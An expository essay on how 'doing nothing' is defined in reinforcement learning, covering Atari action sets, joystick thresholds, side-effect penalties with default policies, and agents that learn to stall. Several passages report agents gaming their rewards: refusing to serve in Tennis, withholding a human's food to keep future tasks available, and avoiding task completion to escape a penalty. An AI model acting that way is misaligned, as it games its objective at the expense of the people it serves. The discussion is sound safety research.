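In their first test, Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents in a simple two-dimensional area, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and 0 if time ran out. They added "bogus" actions that did nothing, to imitate buttons such as "use" in *Doom*, which works only in certain places. Over ten runs of each condition, agents that chose one option from a single list handled a growing list less well than agents that made a separate choice for each button. Extra no-ops can therefore make an environment harder to learn, even though they leave the optimal value unchanged, as extra copies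 of an existing action must.

In Atari, they compared the minimal set, the full 18 actions and a version with separate choices for stick and button. They used six games with five training runs each:

| Game | Minimal set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 4 | No clear difference |
| *Space Invaders* | 6 | No clear difference |
| *Q\*bert* | 6 | No clear difference |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 9 | Separate stick and button scored almost a quarter higher |
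| *Enduro* | 9 | Both full versions beat the minimal set |
| *Gravitar* | 18 | No shorter list to compare |

The *Enduro* result is surprising because the full list offers no new moves in that game, only duplicates. Kanervisto and colleagues don't explain it. One possible reason is that duplicates change how often a random agent makes each move, as they do in *Breakout*.

Results elsewhere depended on the game. In *Doom*, agents with more buttons did better in the harder scenarios. In *Obstacle Tower*, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because random forward and backward moves cancel out. A forward step followed by a backward step is another way to do nothing, though action lists don't label it as a no-op.

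In *StarCraft II*, Kanervisto and colleagues used a different algorithm, IMPALA, on four small tasks. Preventing the agent from choosing unavailable actions, and so from taking accidental no-ops, was crucial for learning to build soldiers and clearly helped with collecting minerals and gas. It made no difference in a navigation task or a small battle. Removing unnecessary actions also helped with building soldiers and collecting resources, where even untrained agents scored better.

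They advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and to add others once the agent learns. That advice is based on a few games, with only three runs per condition in *Obstacle Tower*. Later evidence from Atari is indirect. Farebrother and Castro compared DQN with SAC, an algorithm for continuous controls, and found no link between the size of a game's minimal action set and which algorithm did better. *Bowling*, *Pong* and *Space Invaders* all have six actions, but SAC did better than DQN in *Bowling*, matched it in *Pong* and did worse in *Space Invaders*.

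An action list with several no-ops and a list with only one can describe the same game and give different results. Whoever designs the list has to choose how many no-ops to include.

### Where the joystick's centre ends

In Farebrother and Castro's continuous joystick, the designer chooses where the centre position ends by setting a single number, the threshold τ. The agent sends three values: the stick's distance r from the centre, from 0 to 1; its angle θ; and the pressure on the button, from 0 to 1. The emulator still accepts only the 18 signals, so the program has to convert every stick position into one of nine.

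Their example is a stick at r = 0.61 and θ = 2.53 radians, or about 145 degrees. Its horizontal and vertical positions are

x = 0.61 × cos 2.53 = −0.50

y = 0.61 × sin 2.53 = 0.35

The natural rule treats each axis separately. The stick counts as left if x < −τ, right if x > τ, and centred otherwise, and likewise for down and up. This fits Farebrother and Castro's remark that the diagonal positions are unavailable when τ = 0.9, since a diagonal needs both x and y to exceed τ in absolute value, and on a circle of radius 1 they can't both exceed 0.71.

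The table applies this rule to the example. Its last column gives the share of no-ops among random actions when r, θ and the button value are drawn uniformly from their ranges. For thresholds τ up to 0.71, the stick is centred with probability 1.12τ. The button uses the same threshold and is up with probability τ, so the share is about 1.12τ².

| Threshold | Stick at r = 0.61, θ = 2.53 | Random actions that are no-ops |
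|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Up and left | 10% |
| 0.4 | Left | 18% |
| 0.6 | Centre, so a no-op if the button is up | 40% |

With the 18 discrete actions, the share would be 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent. The stick's position and everything in the game are the same in every row of the table. Only the number the designers chose changes, and it determines whether the player is steering or idle.

The threshold also affects scores. Farebrother and Castro trained agents with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and found that higher values made performance worse. They used 0.5 for their other experiments.

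Defenders of the previous view can still point out that a stick at the exact centre, with r = 0, is a no-op under this rule for every threshold above 0, so the designers choose only how far from the centre the no-op extends. The physical joystick also has to move some distance before it sends a signal.

Which stick positions count as centred also depends on the code. The release notes for version 0.10.0 of the ALE, which introduced the continuous joystick in September 2024, include the lines that apply the threshold. In those lines, the stick counts as left if x < τ, rather than x < −τ, and as down if y < τ. A stick at rest has x = 0 and y = 0, so it would count as down and left. The stick in the example would count as up and left with τ = 0.3, and as down and left with τ = 0.4 or 0.6. A stick would be centred only if x and y both equalled τ.

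Farebrother and Castro may have run a program without this error. They report that their agents favoured "right" at first, as the symmetrical rule predicts for a stick that starts at r = 0.5 and θ = 0, whereas the printed lines would have added "down". In May 2026, the Farama Foundation released a correction to the continuous controls, noting that trying to move down and left had previously produced the wrong action.

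Version 0.10.0 also changed the no-op's entry in the table that maps keyboard keys to actions for human players. The no-op, previously selected by pressing no key, has since been assigned to the E key.

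## The view that the no-op only stands in for a default policy

On the view that the no-op stands in for a default policy, designers have chosen it well if it matches what would normally be done. A no-op does this in some environments but not in others.

The no-op can stand in for a default policy in an example from *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), which covers problems whose state consists of many separate variables. A system administrator can reboot any one machine in a network or do nothing. The do-nothing action provides a default model of how all the machines change over time, so the description of a reboot has to cover only the variables it affects directly. Leaving the network alone for a moment is normal for an administrator, unlike letting go of the steering wheel for a driver.

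### Stopping with a heavy box

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could not add one for every kind of damage a robot can do, so Amodei and colleagues look for a general penalty on changing the environment.

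A penalty for any difference from the starting state would make the agent resist changes that it didn't cause. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a "null policy", in which the agent acts very passively. For example, a robot would stand in place and not move its actuators.

One objection to this view is that suddenly stopping may not be passive for someone carrying a heavy box. We can see why by applying the three senses of doing nothing to a robot that holds a 20-kilogram box at chest height.

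- Null input: the motors receive no command. Unless the arms have brakes, they go slack and the box falls.
- Null effect: the box stays where it is, so the motors have to keep pushing upwards with a force of about 196 newtons.
- Agent switched off: a power cut drops the box or locks the arms, depending on the hardware. If the robot had never run, the box would still be on the other side of the room.

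An empty-handed robot can stand in place without sending any commands, but a robot holding a load can't unless it has brakes. The meaning of "passive" therefore depends on what the robot was doing a moment earlier.

Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing the null action with a policy that is known to be safe but not very good at the task, and then improving on it. By default, the robot could lower the box to the floor or carry it slowly along a route that avoids the vase. They compare this idea to methods from control theory that keep a system within reach of a safe region.

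### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which the wrong default hides damage. Their stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action. A car on a winding road crashes if nobody steers it, so at any point the no-op leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

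Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each item, the car or the coffee, that it damages but that the default would have left intact.

| Default | Outcome of the default | Penalty for a careful drive | Penalty for spilling the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Car wrecked, coffee spilled | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the road | Car intact, coffee in the cup | 0 | 1 |

Some measures penalize every difference from the default, including improvements. If the default is the no-op, a careful drive gets a penalty of 2, because both the car and the coffee end up better off than in the crash that follows the no-op. The agent can lower this penalty to 1 by spilling the coffee.

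The zero in the table's last column assumes that the crash happens at once. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues also compare later steps, assuming that the agent takes only no-ops from then on, and give the k-th later step a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the idle car would crash n steps after the spill, the coffee makes a difference only until then, and the penalty is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ

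With γ = 0.99 and a crash three steps ahead, the penalty is 0.03. On a straight road where the idle car never crashes, the penalty for the same spill would be 1.

Running the no-ops from the start of the episode helps if the car was parked then, because an idle car stays parked and keeps its coffee. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, this comparison also ends in a crash. If nobody had turned the agent on, the human would presumably have kept driving. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the point from cars to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm.

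Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "following the road" as the default instead. They admit that such a default is hard to define without knowing the task. For the robot with the box, the equivalent is to put the box down, and for a pilot it might be to hold course. These actions have little in common except that a competent person would consider them uneventful.

### A default that filters out what would happen anyway

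*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses a default policy for a different purpose. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

The agent therefore earns an extra reward for still being able to do other tasks. Each possible future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. If the agent needs Nᵢ(s) steps to get there from state s, the extra reward is

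r_extra(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], where the sum runs over all future tasks

E is the average over chance events, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before then, because Krakovna and colleagues treat γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

This reward creates a problem in worlds that change on their own. If a human eats a dish of food, no future task can use it, so the agent gains by taking the food away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the default policy for a purpose other than the current task. To test for it, they remove the task reward and leave only the extra reward. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy then has a higher expected return from the starting state than the default policy.

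To remove the incentive, they run the default policy in parallel from the start of the episode. If it would have reached state b by now, the agent's score for task i becomes

E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

The agent now gets credit for a task only if the default policy would have left that task achievable too, and the agent gains nothing by being closer to the goal than b is.

The smallest example from Krakovna and colleagues has two states and two actions. The dish starts uneaten, and the agent can either let the human eat it, which is permanent, or hold it back for another step. The table gives the return from the extra reward alone, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and an equal chance that the future task needs the dish uneaten or eaten. The last row adds a default policy that Krakovna and colleagues do not consider.

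| Default policy | Let the human eat | Keep holding the dish back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.950 |
| Let the human eat | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Hold the dish back | 0.500 | 0.950 |

Without a default, the agent does better by withholding the food. Making it the default to let the human eat removes that incentive, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the same happens in every deterministic environment. But the proof works for any default policy, so it does not help a designer choose one. If the designer chose "hold the dish back" as the default, the agent would withhold the food, and by definition this would not count as interference.

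Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In "Sushi", a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry human. In "Vase", the shortest path runs through a vase. In "Box", the agent can push a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path. In a variant of the puzzle game *Sokoban*, the agent collects coins and may push boxes in ways it can't undo. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the rest) per episode after training. "Reversibility" is a common alternative that rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state.

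| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three coins. A neural-network approximation handled that puzzle but was less reliable. The agent using it caused 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. In Sushi, adding the default reduced the approximate version's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

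All these experiments used the no-op as the default. The agent learned the no-op's effects by trying it, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it hadn't yet tried it. The experiments show that a default can filter out the human's meal, but they didn't test whether any policy other than the no-op would work as the default.

Krakovna and colleagues also disagree with Amodei and colleagues that a default should be a safe course of action. They want it to represent the normal course of events. Its outcomes may be bad, but they aren't side effects because the agent didn't cause them. Lindner and colleagues side with Amodei and colleagues and want a policy that harms neither the environment nor the agent. These aims conflict whenever the normal course of events is harmful. If a vase is about to fall off a shelf, an agent following Krakovna and colleagues' default would let it fall,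 while one following a safe default might catch it.

Even with a fixed default policy, chance events can make the default outcome ambiguous. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a human walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should leave the human alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. This requires comparing each episode with what the default policy would have led to given the same chance events. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

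### What Lindner and colleagues propose

Lindner and colleagues accept that inaction is often safe, for instance for a cleaning robot. For tasks that need continuous control, they suggest that experts could design a safe policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider this an open problem that researchers have to solve before such penalties can be used for these tasks.

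They also propose changing what the agent is assumed to do after its action. A robot that jumps and then takes only no-ops can't prepare for its landing, so the forecast exaggerates the harm. On the winding road, the same assumption hides harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead. Naiff and Goel consider a related compromise, in which the agent commits to a plan for several steps and compares the result with taking no-ops for the same period. The plan for a jump would then include the landing, but the car would still crash in the no-op comparison.

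Lindner and colleagues also propose comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any movement can eventually change the outcome. Suppose the probability of rain on a given day next month is 0.4 whether or not a robot moves now, but its movement reshuffles which days are wet. The weather that day then differs between the two cases with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a penalty based on the actual weather discourages every action. The probability of rain is the same in both cases, so a penalty based on the difference in probability is 0. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that used this idea.

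They also suggest drawing a causal graph of the task, to separate the changes the designer wanted from the rest, and asking people for feedback. A large penalty could prompt the agent to request feedback instead of only lowering its reward.

A better default doesn't fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. In one example, an AI maximises a chemical plant's production and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. The idle plant is a clear default, but the AI may still choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, because the penalty depends on mass and ignores toxicity.

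### Methods that need no no-op

Some methods need no default because they don't compare the agent's actions with inaction. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising "empowerment", a measure in bits of how precisely an agent can control its future. An agent with a key has more empowerment than one locked in a small room. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent could also lower its empowerment, and so its penalty, by destroying a vase, because it could then no longer break it.

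Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for what others can still achieve when it has finished. When the agent finishes in state s, it receives an additional

γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s), where the sum runs over the possible value functions V of the others

Each V gives the return that some other agent could expect from s, P(V) is the probability that V is correct, and α₂ sets how much the agent cares about those returns. The formula contains neither a no-op nor a default policy.

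In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that needed a key, and there was only one key. Both agents acted at the same time, and the first also received α₂ times the second's reward.

| α₂ | First agent's return | Second agent's return | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key |
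| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent go first |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so it is worthwhile when α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ is above 1.

This method rewards helping as well as not harming. To reward only the avoidance of harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In an example where agents share a doll, the original formula leads the acting agent to move the doll closer to most of them. The modified formula leads it to leave the doll where it is, because moving it would hurt one of them. The modified formula again has a baseline, the starting state. It seems that a designer who wants the agent to distinguish harming from failing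 to help has to specify a reference point, whether or not it is a no-op.

The method also requires the designer to obtain the value functions, perhaps by watching the environment or by crowdsourcing, and to put different agents' rewards on a common scale. The agent may avoid finishing its task so that it escapes a penalty for the state in which it leaves the others.

### An action that hands over control

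In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) add a "lazy" action to an ordinary MDP, which leaves the decision to a given default policy. They penalise every other action so that the agent takes control only when it matters. They present this as making agents easier to interpret, since the moments when an agent takes control show which decisions it treats as critical.

The no-op becomes a special case, in which the default policy always takes the no-op. The corridor from the beginning shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the floor is still, γ is 0.9 and each non-lazy action costs 0.05. If the default is to walk right, the robot is lazy all the way and earns 0.729 from cell 1. If the default is the no-op, the robot has to take control four times and earns

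0.729 − 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.557

With a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the agent never leaves cell 1 under the no-op default, because the total penalty for walking to the goal exceeds the value of reaching it. Under the other default, the agent still reaches the goal without any penalty.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) adds a similar action, which hands one time step to an expert policy. The system estimates whether deferring now or acting now gives the better long-term outcome. When the system does nothing, the expert decides the patient's treatment.

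*Timing is Everything* (2022) studies settings where each action has a cost, and argues that adding a "zero action" to the list may not be the best solution. Its method uses one policy to propose an action and another to decide whether to carry it out. Doing nothing is then no longer on the list of actions, but the environment must still define what happens when the second policy rejects a proposed action.

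Software sometimes needs a default for steps when no action is sent. In *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024), actions take a random time to arrive, so at some steps no action may have been assigned. The model therefore includes a default queue of actions to fill the gap, and this queue determines what the environment receives when the agent sends nothing.

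### Who chooses the default

Designers wanted a general penalty because they couldn't list everything the agent should leave alone, and a default policy seems to bring back that problem. A no-op takes one line in an action list and can serve any task, but a default policy such as "follow the road" needs rules for lanes, junctions and other cars. A designer who can write those rules could arguably put them straight into the reward.

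Related methods have the same problem. Amodei and colleagues consider making the agent uncertain about its reward so that it avoids large changes, but find that this also needs a baseline. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the test worlds of that name, compares choosing a risk-averse policy with choosing a baseline, and leaves finding a good one to future work.

Choosing a no-op takes some judgement, as choosing a default policy does. Somebody decided how far a continuous joystick can move before it stops counting as centred, and the *Minecraft* competitors whose agents attacked by default changed what counted as doing nothing. In a static room, though, choosing the no-op takes almost no judgement.

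A better reply is that a default can be crude and still be useful, because it has to specify only one acceptable course of action in each situation, whereas a reward has to rank all the outcomes. On the winding road, slowing down and stopping at the roadside would be a poor way to reach a destination, but it wouldn't spill the coffee. The measure that counts only damage therefore gives a spill the same penalty with this default as with "follow the road". Under that measure, the default's mistakes matter only where it causes damage itself.

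Designers could also learn the default from what people already do, as in the medical example, where the expert policy comes from existing practice. This requires less judgement but copies people's bad habits. If drivers on a road usually throw litter out of the window, a default learned from them removes the penalty for littering, just as the crash removed the penalty for spilling coffee.

Finally, designers could keep the no-op and check where it is safe. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) studies decisions in which some options expire and others remain available. Its policy considers only the expiring options if a condition certifies that this is safe, for instance because waiting is known to carry no penalty. Otherwise it uses estimates of each option's value to decide which ones to keep. The paper is about timing, not side effects, but designers could use a similar check to determine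 when a no-op is an adequate default and when the agent needs another one. Some power-grid agents already simulate the do-nothing action before they decide whether to intervene. Their check works because engineers have set a limit on the load each line can carry.

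## What the no-op does in Atari games and other running worlds

On Atari, the no-op is equivalent to letting go of the joystick, and its effect depends on the game. Some games stand still until the player presses a button. In others, the opponents or the player's own character keep moving, or the air supply keeps running down, and a few seconds of no-ops can lose a life.

### Games that freeze until a button press

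In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. On the original arcade machine, the player pressed a "serve" button to make a ball appear, according to its manual, *Breakout*. On the Atari 2600, the fire button does this. Farama Foundation's *Breakout* warns that an agent that keeps choosing the no-op leaves the game idle, earns no reward and never reaches the end of the episode. The agent also has to serve again after each lost life, so many programmers use a "fire reset" wrapper that presses the button for it.

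The Farama Foundation lists eight games that freeze like this:

| Game | Action that starts it | Needed again after a lost life |
|---|---|---|
| *Bank Heist* | Any movement | Yes |
| *Bowling* | Fire | Yes |
| *Breakout* | Fire | Yes |
| *Donkey Kong* | Fire | No |
| *Human Cannonball* | Fire | Yes |
| *Space War* | Fire or up | Yes |
| *Tennis* | Fire | Yes |
| *Trondead* | Any action | No |

*Trondead* is unusual because the no-op itself seems to start the game. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, found that none of the actions changed the console's memory in the first state, and started the game by taking a single no-op. Nelson suspects that the emulator had not finished setting up the memory.

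Before the start of the other seven games, the no-op is a null input, the screen stays the same, and the game looks as it would with nobody at the controls. All three senses of doing nothing agree, as they did for the robot on the still floor. They stop agreeing at the serve, because the ball then moves and a player who takes only no-ops will eventually miss it.

In *Breakout*, the no-op means no change of position rather than no signal. The game's original controller, the paddle, is a knob that sends the console a voltage depending on how far the player has turned it. As Nelson points out, the console therefore receives a position in every frame, even when nobody touches the knob. The ALE imitates this by storing a position, which "left" and "right" change by a fixed amount and the no-op leaves unchanged. Six of the ALE's games work this way, including *Pong*. In these games the console's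 128 bytes of memory don't hold the complete state, because the game can continue differently from two moments with identical memory if the stored positions differ.

### Games that keep running

*Pac-Man* (1982), a guide to the Atari version of the game, explains that Pac-Man keeps moving with no hand on the joystick until he hits a wall, a ghost stops him or the player changes his direction. *Ms. Pac-Man*, the sequel that researchers use more often, almost certainly behaves the same way. The no-op here means "carry on", as it does for the moving character in the walled room, and between junctions it has the same result as pushing the stick the way Pac-Man is already going.

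In the racing game *Enduro*, the no-op probably leaves the car's speed unchanged. The joystick's red button is the accelerator, according to Activision's *Enduro* (1983), the manual for the Atari version. The manual for the version on the ZX Spectrum, a home computer, is reproduced in World of Spectrum's *Enduro* and tells players that the car maintains its speed when they let go of the accelerator and that they must brake to slow down. *Enduro (Atari 2600)*, a review by Brie on a personal website, describes the Atari car as being in constant cruise control, with the button raising its speed and a pull on the stick lowering it. The review is weak evidence, but it fits the minimal action set in Farama Foundation's *Enduro*, which includes "down" on its own and combined with left and right.

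The result of a no-op in *Enduro* depends on what the driver did earlier. A car at top speed keeps racing towards the next car in its lane. The driver must pass 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day to keep playing, so the game ends if the car never starts moving.

In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. According to the documentation for JAXAtari's *Seaquest*, a version of the game rebuilt for research, oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and a player who doesn't surface in time loses the submarine and one of the rescued divers. Repeating the no-op under water therefore eventually destroys the submarine, although no single no-op looks harmful. Bellemare and colleagues use *Seaquest* to illustrate the limits of short-sighted planning. Their breadth-first search, which tried every sequence of actions, could look only about a third of a second ahead,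 far less time than the submarine takes to run out of air.

In *Pong*, the no-op is sometimes as good as any other action. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that after the agent has hit the ball back, it can take any action without losing points until the ball returns.

In *Boxing*, the opponent scores against a player who stands still. Bellemare and colleagues tested each action, including the no-op, by repeating it for the whole game. They reported only the best result, a 25-point loss, so standing still lost by at least 25 points. An agent that acted at random lost by only 1 point.

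In all the cases in the table, the no-op is a null input and has the same result as if the player had left the room at that moment. They differ in the other two comparisons.

| Situation | After a no-op | Null effect? | Same as if nobody had ever played? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* or *Tennis*, before the first serve | Nothing happens | Yes | Yes |
| *Breakout*, ball in play | Ball moves, paddle stays | No | No, there would be no ball |
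| *Pac-Man*, in a corridor | Pac-Man moves on | No | No, he would not have taken the player's route |
| *Enduro*, at speed | Car keeps its speed | No | No, the car would never have sped up |
| *Seaquest*, under water | Oxygen falls | No | No, the submarine would not have moved there |

A no-op leaves the environment unchanged only if nothing was already happening in it. In a running game, the effects of earlier actions continue during a no-op, and they can be as drastic as anything the player might do next.

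### How often an action changes anything

The reverse also happens, when an action that looks active has the same result as a no-op. Nelson measured how much the choice of action matters by estimating the branching factor of 103 Atari games, the average number of new states that a player can reach from a given state. For each game, Nelson's program started from the first state, tried every sequence of actions and counted the distinct states until there were more than a million. If the program has found s states by frame f, the branching factor b is the solution of

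s = 1 + b + b² + … + bᶠ

The games offer between 3 and 18 actions, but their median branching factor was 1.19, and 79 of the 103 games had branching factors below 2. *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Enduro* both have nine actions in their minimal sets, but their branching factors were 1.03 and 2.66, respectively.

The branching factor can be low for two reasons. Games ignore some inputs, as when a *Space Invaders* player presses fire with a shot already in the air. Different sequences of actions can also lead to the same state, as when a *Breakout* player moves the paddle around while the ball is away and returns it to the same spot. Only an ignored input is equivalent to a no-op when the player sends it, and the branching factor doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

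The estimates also cover very little play. With b = 1.03, the formula reaches a million states after about 350 frames, or six seconds, and with b = 2.66 it takes about 14 frames, less than a quarter of a second. The choice of action may matter much more or much less later in the game, and Nelson suggests measuring the variation between frames as a next step.

Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, count the effects of each action separately and use the counts for training. Their agents explore Minigrid's rooms, where "pick up" does nothing unless there is an object in front of the agent, and "go forward" does nothing in front of a wall. For every action a, the program records U(a), the number of times the agent has used it, and E(a), the number of times the state was different afterwards. It then computes a bonus

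B(a) = (η^(1 − E(a)/U(a)) − 1) / (η − 1)

with η = 40. An action that always changes the state has a bonus of 0. One that does so half the time has a bonus of 0.14, and one that does so a tenth of the time has 0.68. The agent receives the bonus only on steps where the state does change, divided by the square root of the number of times it has seen the new state in that episode. It therefore earns most for making a rarely useful action work.

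In one test, Seurin and colleagues trained agents without reward for the task itself, which was to find a key, unlock a room and pick up a ball. The agent with this bonus still completed the task in 7 per cent of episodes, while agents using three other exploration methods did so in 0.6 per cent or less. The other agents tried picking up, dropping and toggling, but mostly where these actions had no effect.

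Seurin and colleagues introduce an "effective" action as one whose result differs from what would have happened if the agent had taken no action. Their formula for E(a), however, compares the new state with the previous one. In rooms where nothing moves by itself, the two definitions agree. On the conveyor belt from the beginning, they give opposite results for "left":

| From cell | "Left" leads to | No-op leads to | Differs from the no-op? | Differs from the previous state? |
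|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes | No |

The formula would count "left" as effective only when the robot bumps into the wall, and count every no-op as effective. A version for *Pac-Man* or *Enduro* would have to compare each action with a simulated no-op.

### Agents that learn to do nothing

In *Tennis*, refusing to serve beat every learning agent in Bellemare and colleagues' tests, and a simple calculation shows why training leads there. Suppose an agent gains 1 for each point it wins and loses 1 for each point it loses. If it wins a share p of the points, a serve is worth

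p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. A beginner who wins one point in ten loses 0.8 per serve, while the no-op costs nothing. Serving pays only once p is above one half, and the agent can't get that good without first serving many times at a loss. Toromanoff and colleagues report the same pattern in *Pitfall*, a jungle adventure in which random exploration brings far more negative reward than positive. Agents there also learn to do nothing.

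An agent can also stall without having learned that stalling increases its reward. Before the serve in *Breakout*, the screen doesn't change, so an agent whose choice depends only on the screen makes the same choice every time. If that choice is the no-op, the agent never serves unless it sometimes acts at random. Sticky actions don't help, because they only repeat the no-op. An agent that acts at random on 1 per cent of its decisions, with four actions to choose from, presses fire once in 400 decisions on average, or about every 27 seconds of play with a frame skip of four.

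In *Breakout*, an agent exploring at random serves the ball sooner with all 18 actions than with the minimal set. The Farama Foundation notes that any action that includes the fire button serves the ball, and 9 of the 18 do, compared with 1 of the 4 in the minimal set. An agent that needs 400 decisions on average to serve with the minimal set would therefore need 200 with all 18. Toromanoff and colleagues expected the longer list to slow down learning, and it still may, since the agent has more values to estimate.

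DQN and its successors learn from a replay memory, a store of past steps. Toromanoff and colleagues found that this memory fills with useless steps when an agent stalls because it hasn't pressed the start key. Their practice of ending episodes only when the game is over makes the problem worse, because the agent can get stuck again after every lost life.

Evaluators limit episode length so that stalled games end. Bellemare and colleagues stopped every episode after five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, and many later experiments allowed 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues object that these caps don't prevent passivity, since agents in *Tennis* still learn not to serve. They also argue that the caps distort results in other games, because in an easy game every good agent survives to the limit and gets nearly the same score. They replaced the cap with a rule that ends an episode after five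 minutes without reward, and kept only a practical limit of 100 hours.

The time allowed changes how good an agent looks. The table gives Rainbow's scores in their tests, again on the scale where 100 is the human world record.

| Limit on each episode | Median score | Mean score | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35 | 14.86 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61 | 17.09 | 1 |
| 5 minutes without reward | 2.83 | 24.54 | 3 |

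The limit on time without reward is necessary because the agent doesn't cause every stall. In *Battle Zone*, an emulator fault consistently left the game in a state where every action was, in effect, a no-op, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. One hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames, so without the limit, ten episodes of that length would exceed the training budget of 200 million frames.

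Ending a stalled episode doesn't penalise the agent for stalling. An agent that never serves in *Tennis* still finishes with 0, which is more than it would get by playing badly.

### Copying players who pause

No-ops cause a related problem when an agent learns by imitating recorded play instead of by trial and error. Suppose a person plays *Breakout* and waits two seconds before each serve. A frame skip of four gives 15 decisions per second, so for each serve the recording contains 30 no-ops followed by one "fire", all with the same screen. An imitator that sees only the screen should learn to take the no-op with probability 30/31, or about 97 per cent.

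If the imitator samples its actions from these probabilities, it behaves much like the person and waits two seconds on average. If it always takes the most likely action, it never serves. Small errors in the probabilities also matter, because an imitator that puts the no-op at 99.9 per cent takes 999 no-ops on average before each "fire" and so waits more than a minute.

In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent to play *Minecraft* from videos of human players. Doing nothing was the players' most common action, and early versions of the agent did nothing far more often than the players had. The researchers removed idle frames from the training data, and the agent became better at crafting items.

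Removing all the no-ops from a recording is right before a serve in *Breakout*, where they are wasted time, and harmless during the quiet spells in *Pong*, where any action will do. In *Enduro*, however, the no-op is the only action that holds the car straight at a steady speed, so an imitator that had never seen one could only steer, accelerate or brake. Dropping only the long pauses might avoid some of this damage, but a cut-off that suits one game could be wrong for another.

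### Worlds that do not wait for a decision

All the games so far run in an emulator that stops while the agent decides. Bellemare and colleagues ran a planning program on Atari games that took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which then lasted five frames, or a twelfth of a second. With these pauses, it scored 290,700 in *Asterix*, where their best learning agent scored 987.

If the game had run at normal speed, 900 frames would have passed during each decision. The program would have made 20 choices in a five-minute episode instead of 3,600, and something else would have determined the input for more than 99 per cent of the frames. Faster computers shorten the delay, but any agent in a world that doesn't pause while it computes needs a rule for that time.

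When no new action has arrived, the obvious rule is to execute the no-op, and another is to repeat the last action. The two are equivalent in a corridor of *Pac-Man*. In *Breakout*, repeating "left" runs the paddle into the wall, while the no-op leaves it where it is. In *Enduro*, repeating "fire" accelerates the car to top speed, while the no-op keeps it at its current speed. A default queue of actions, as in the 2024 work on random execution delays, can supply a different action for each step of the gap.

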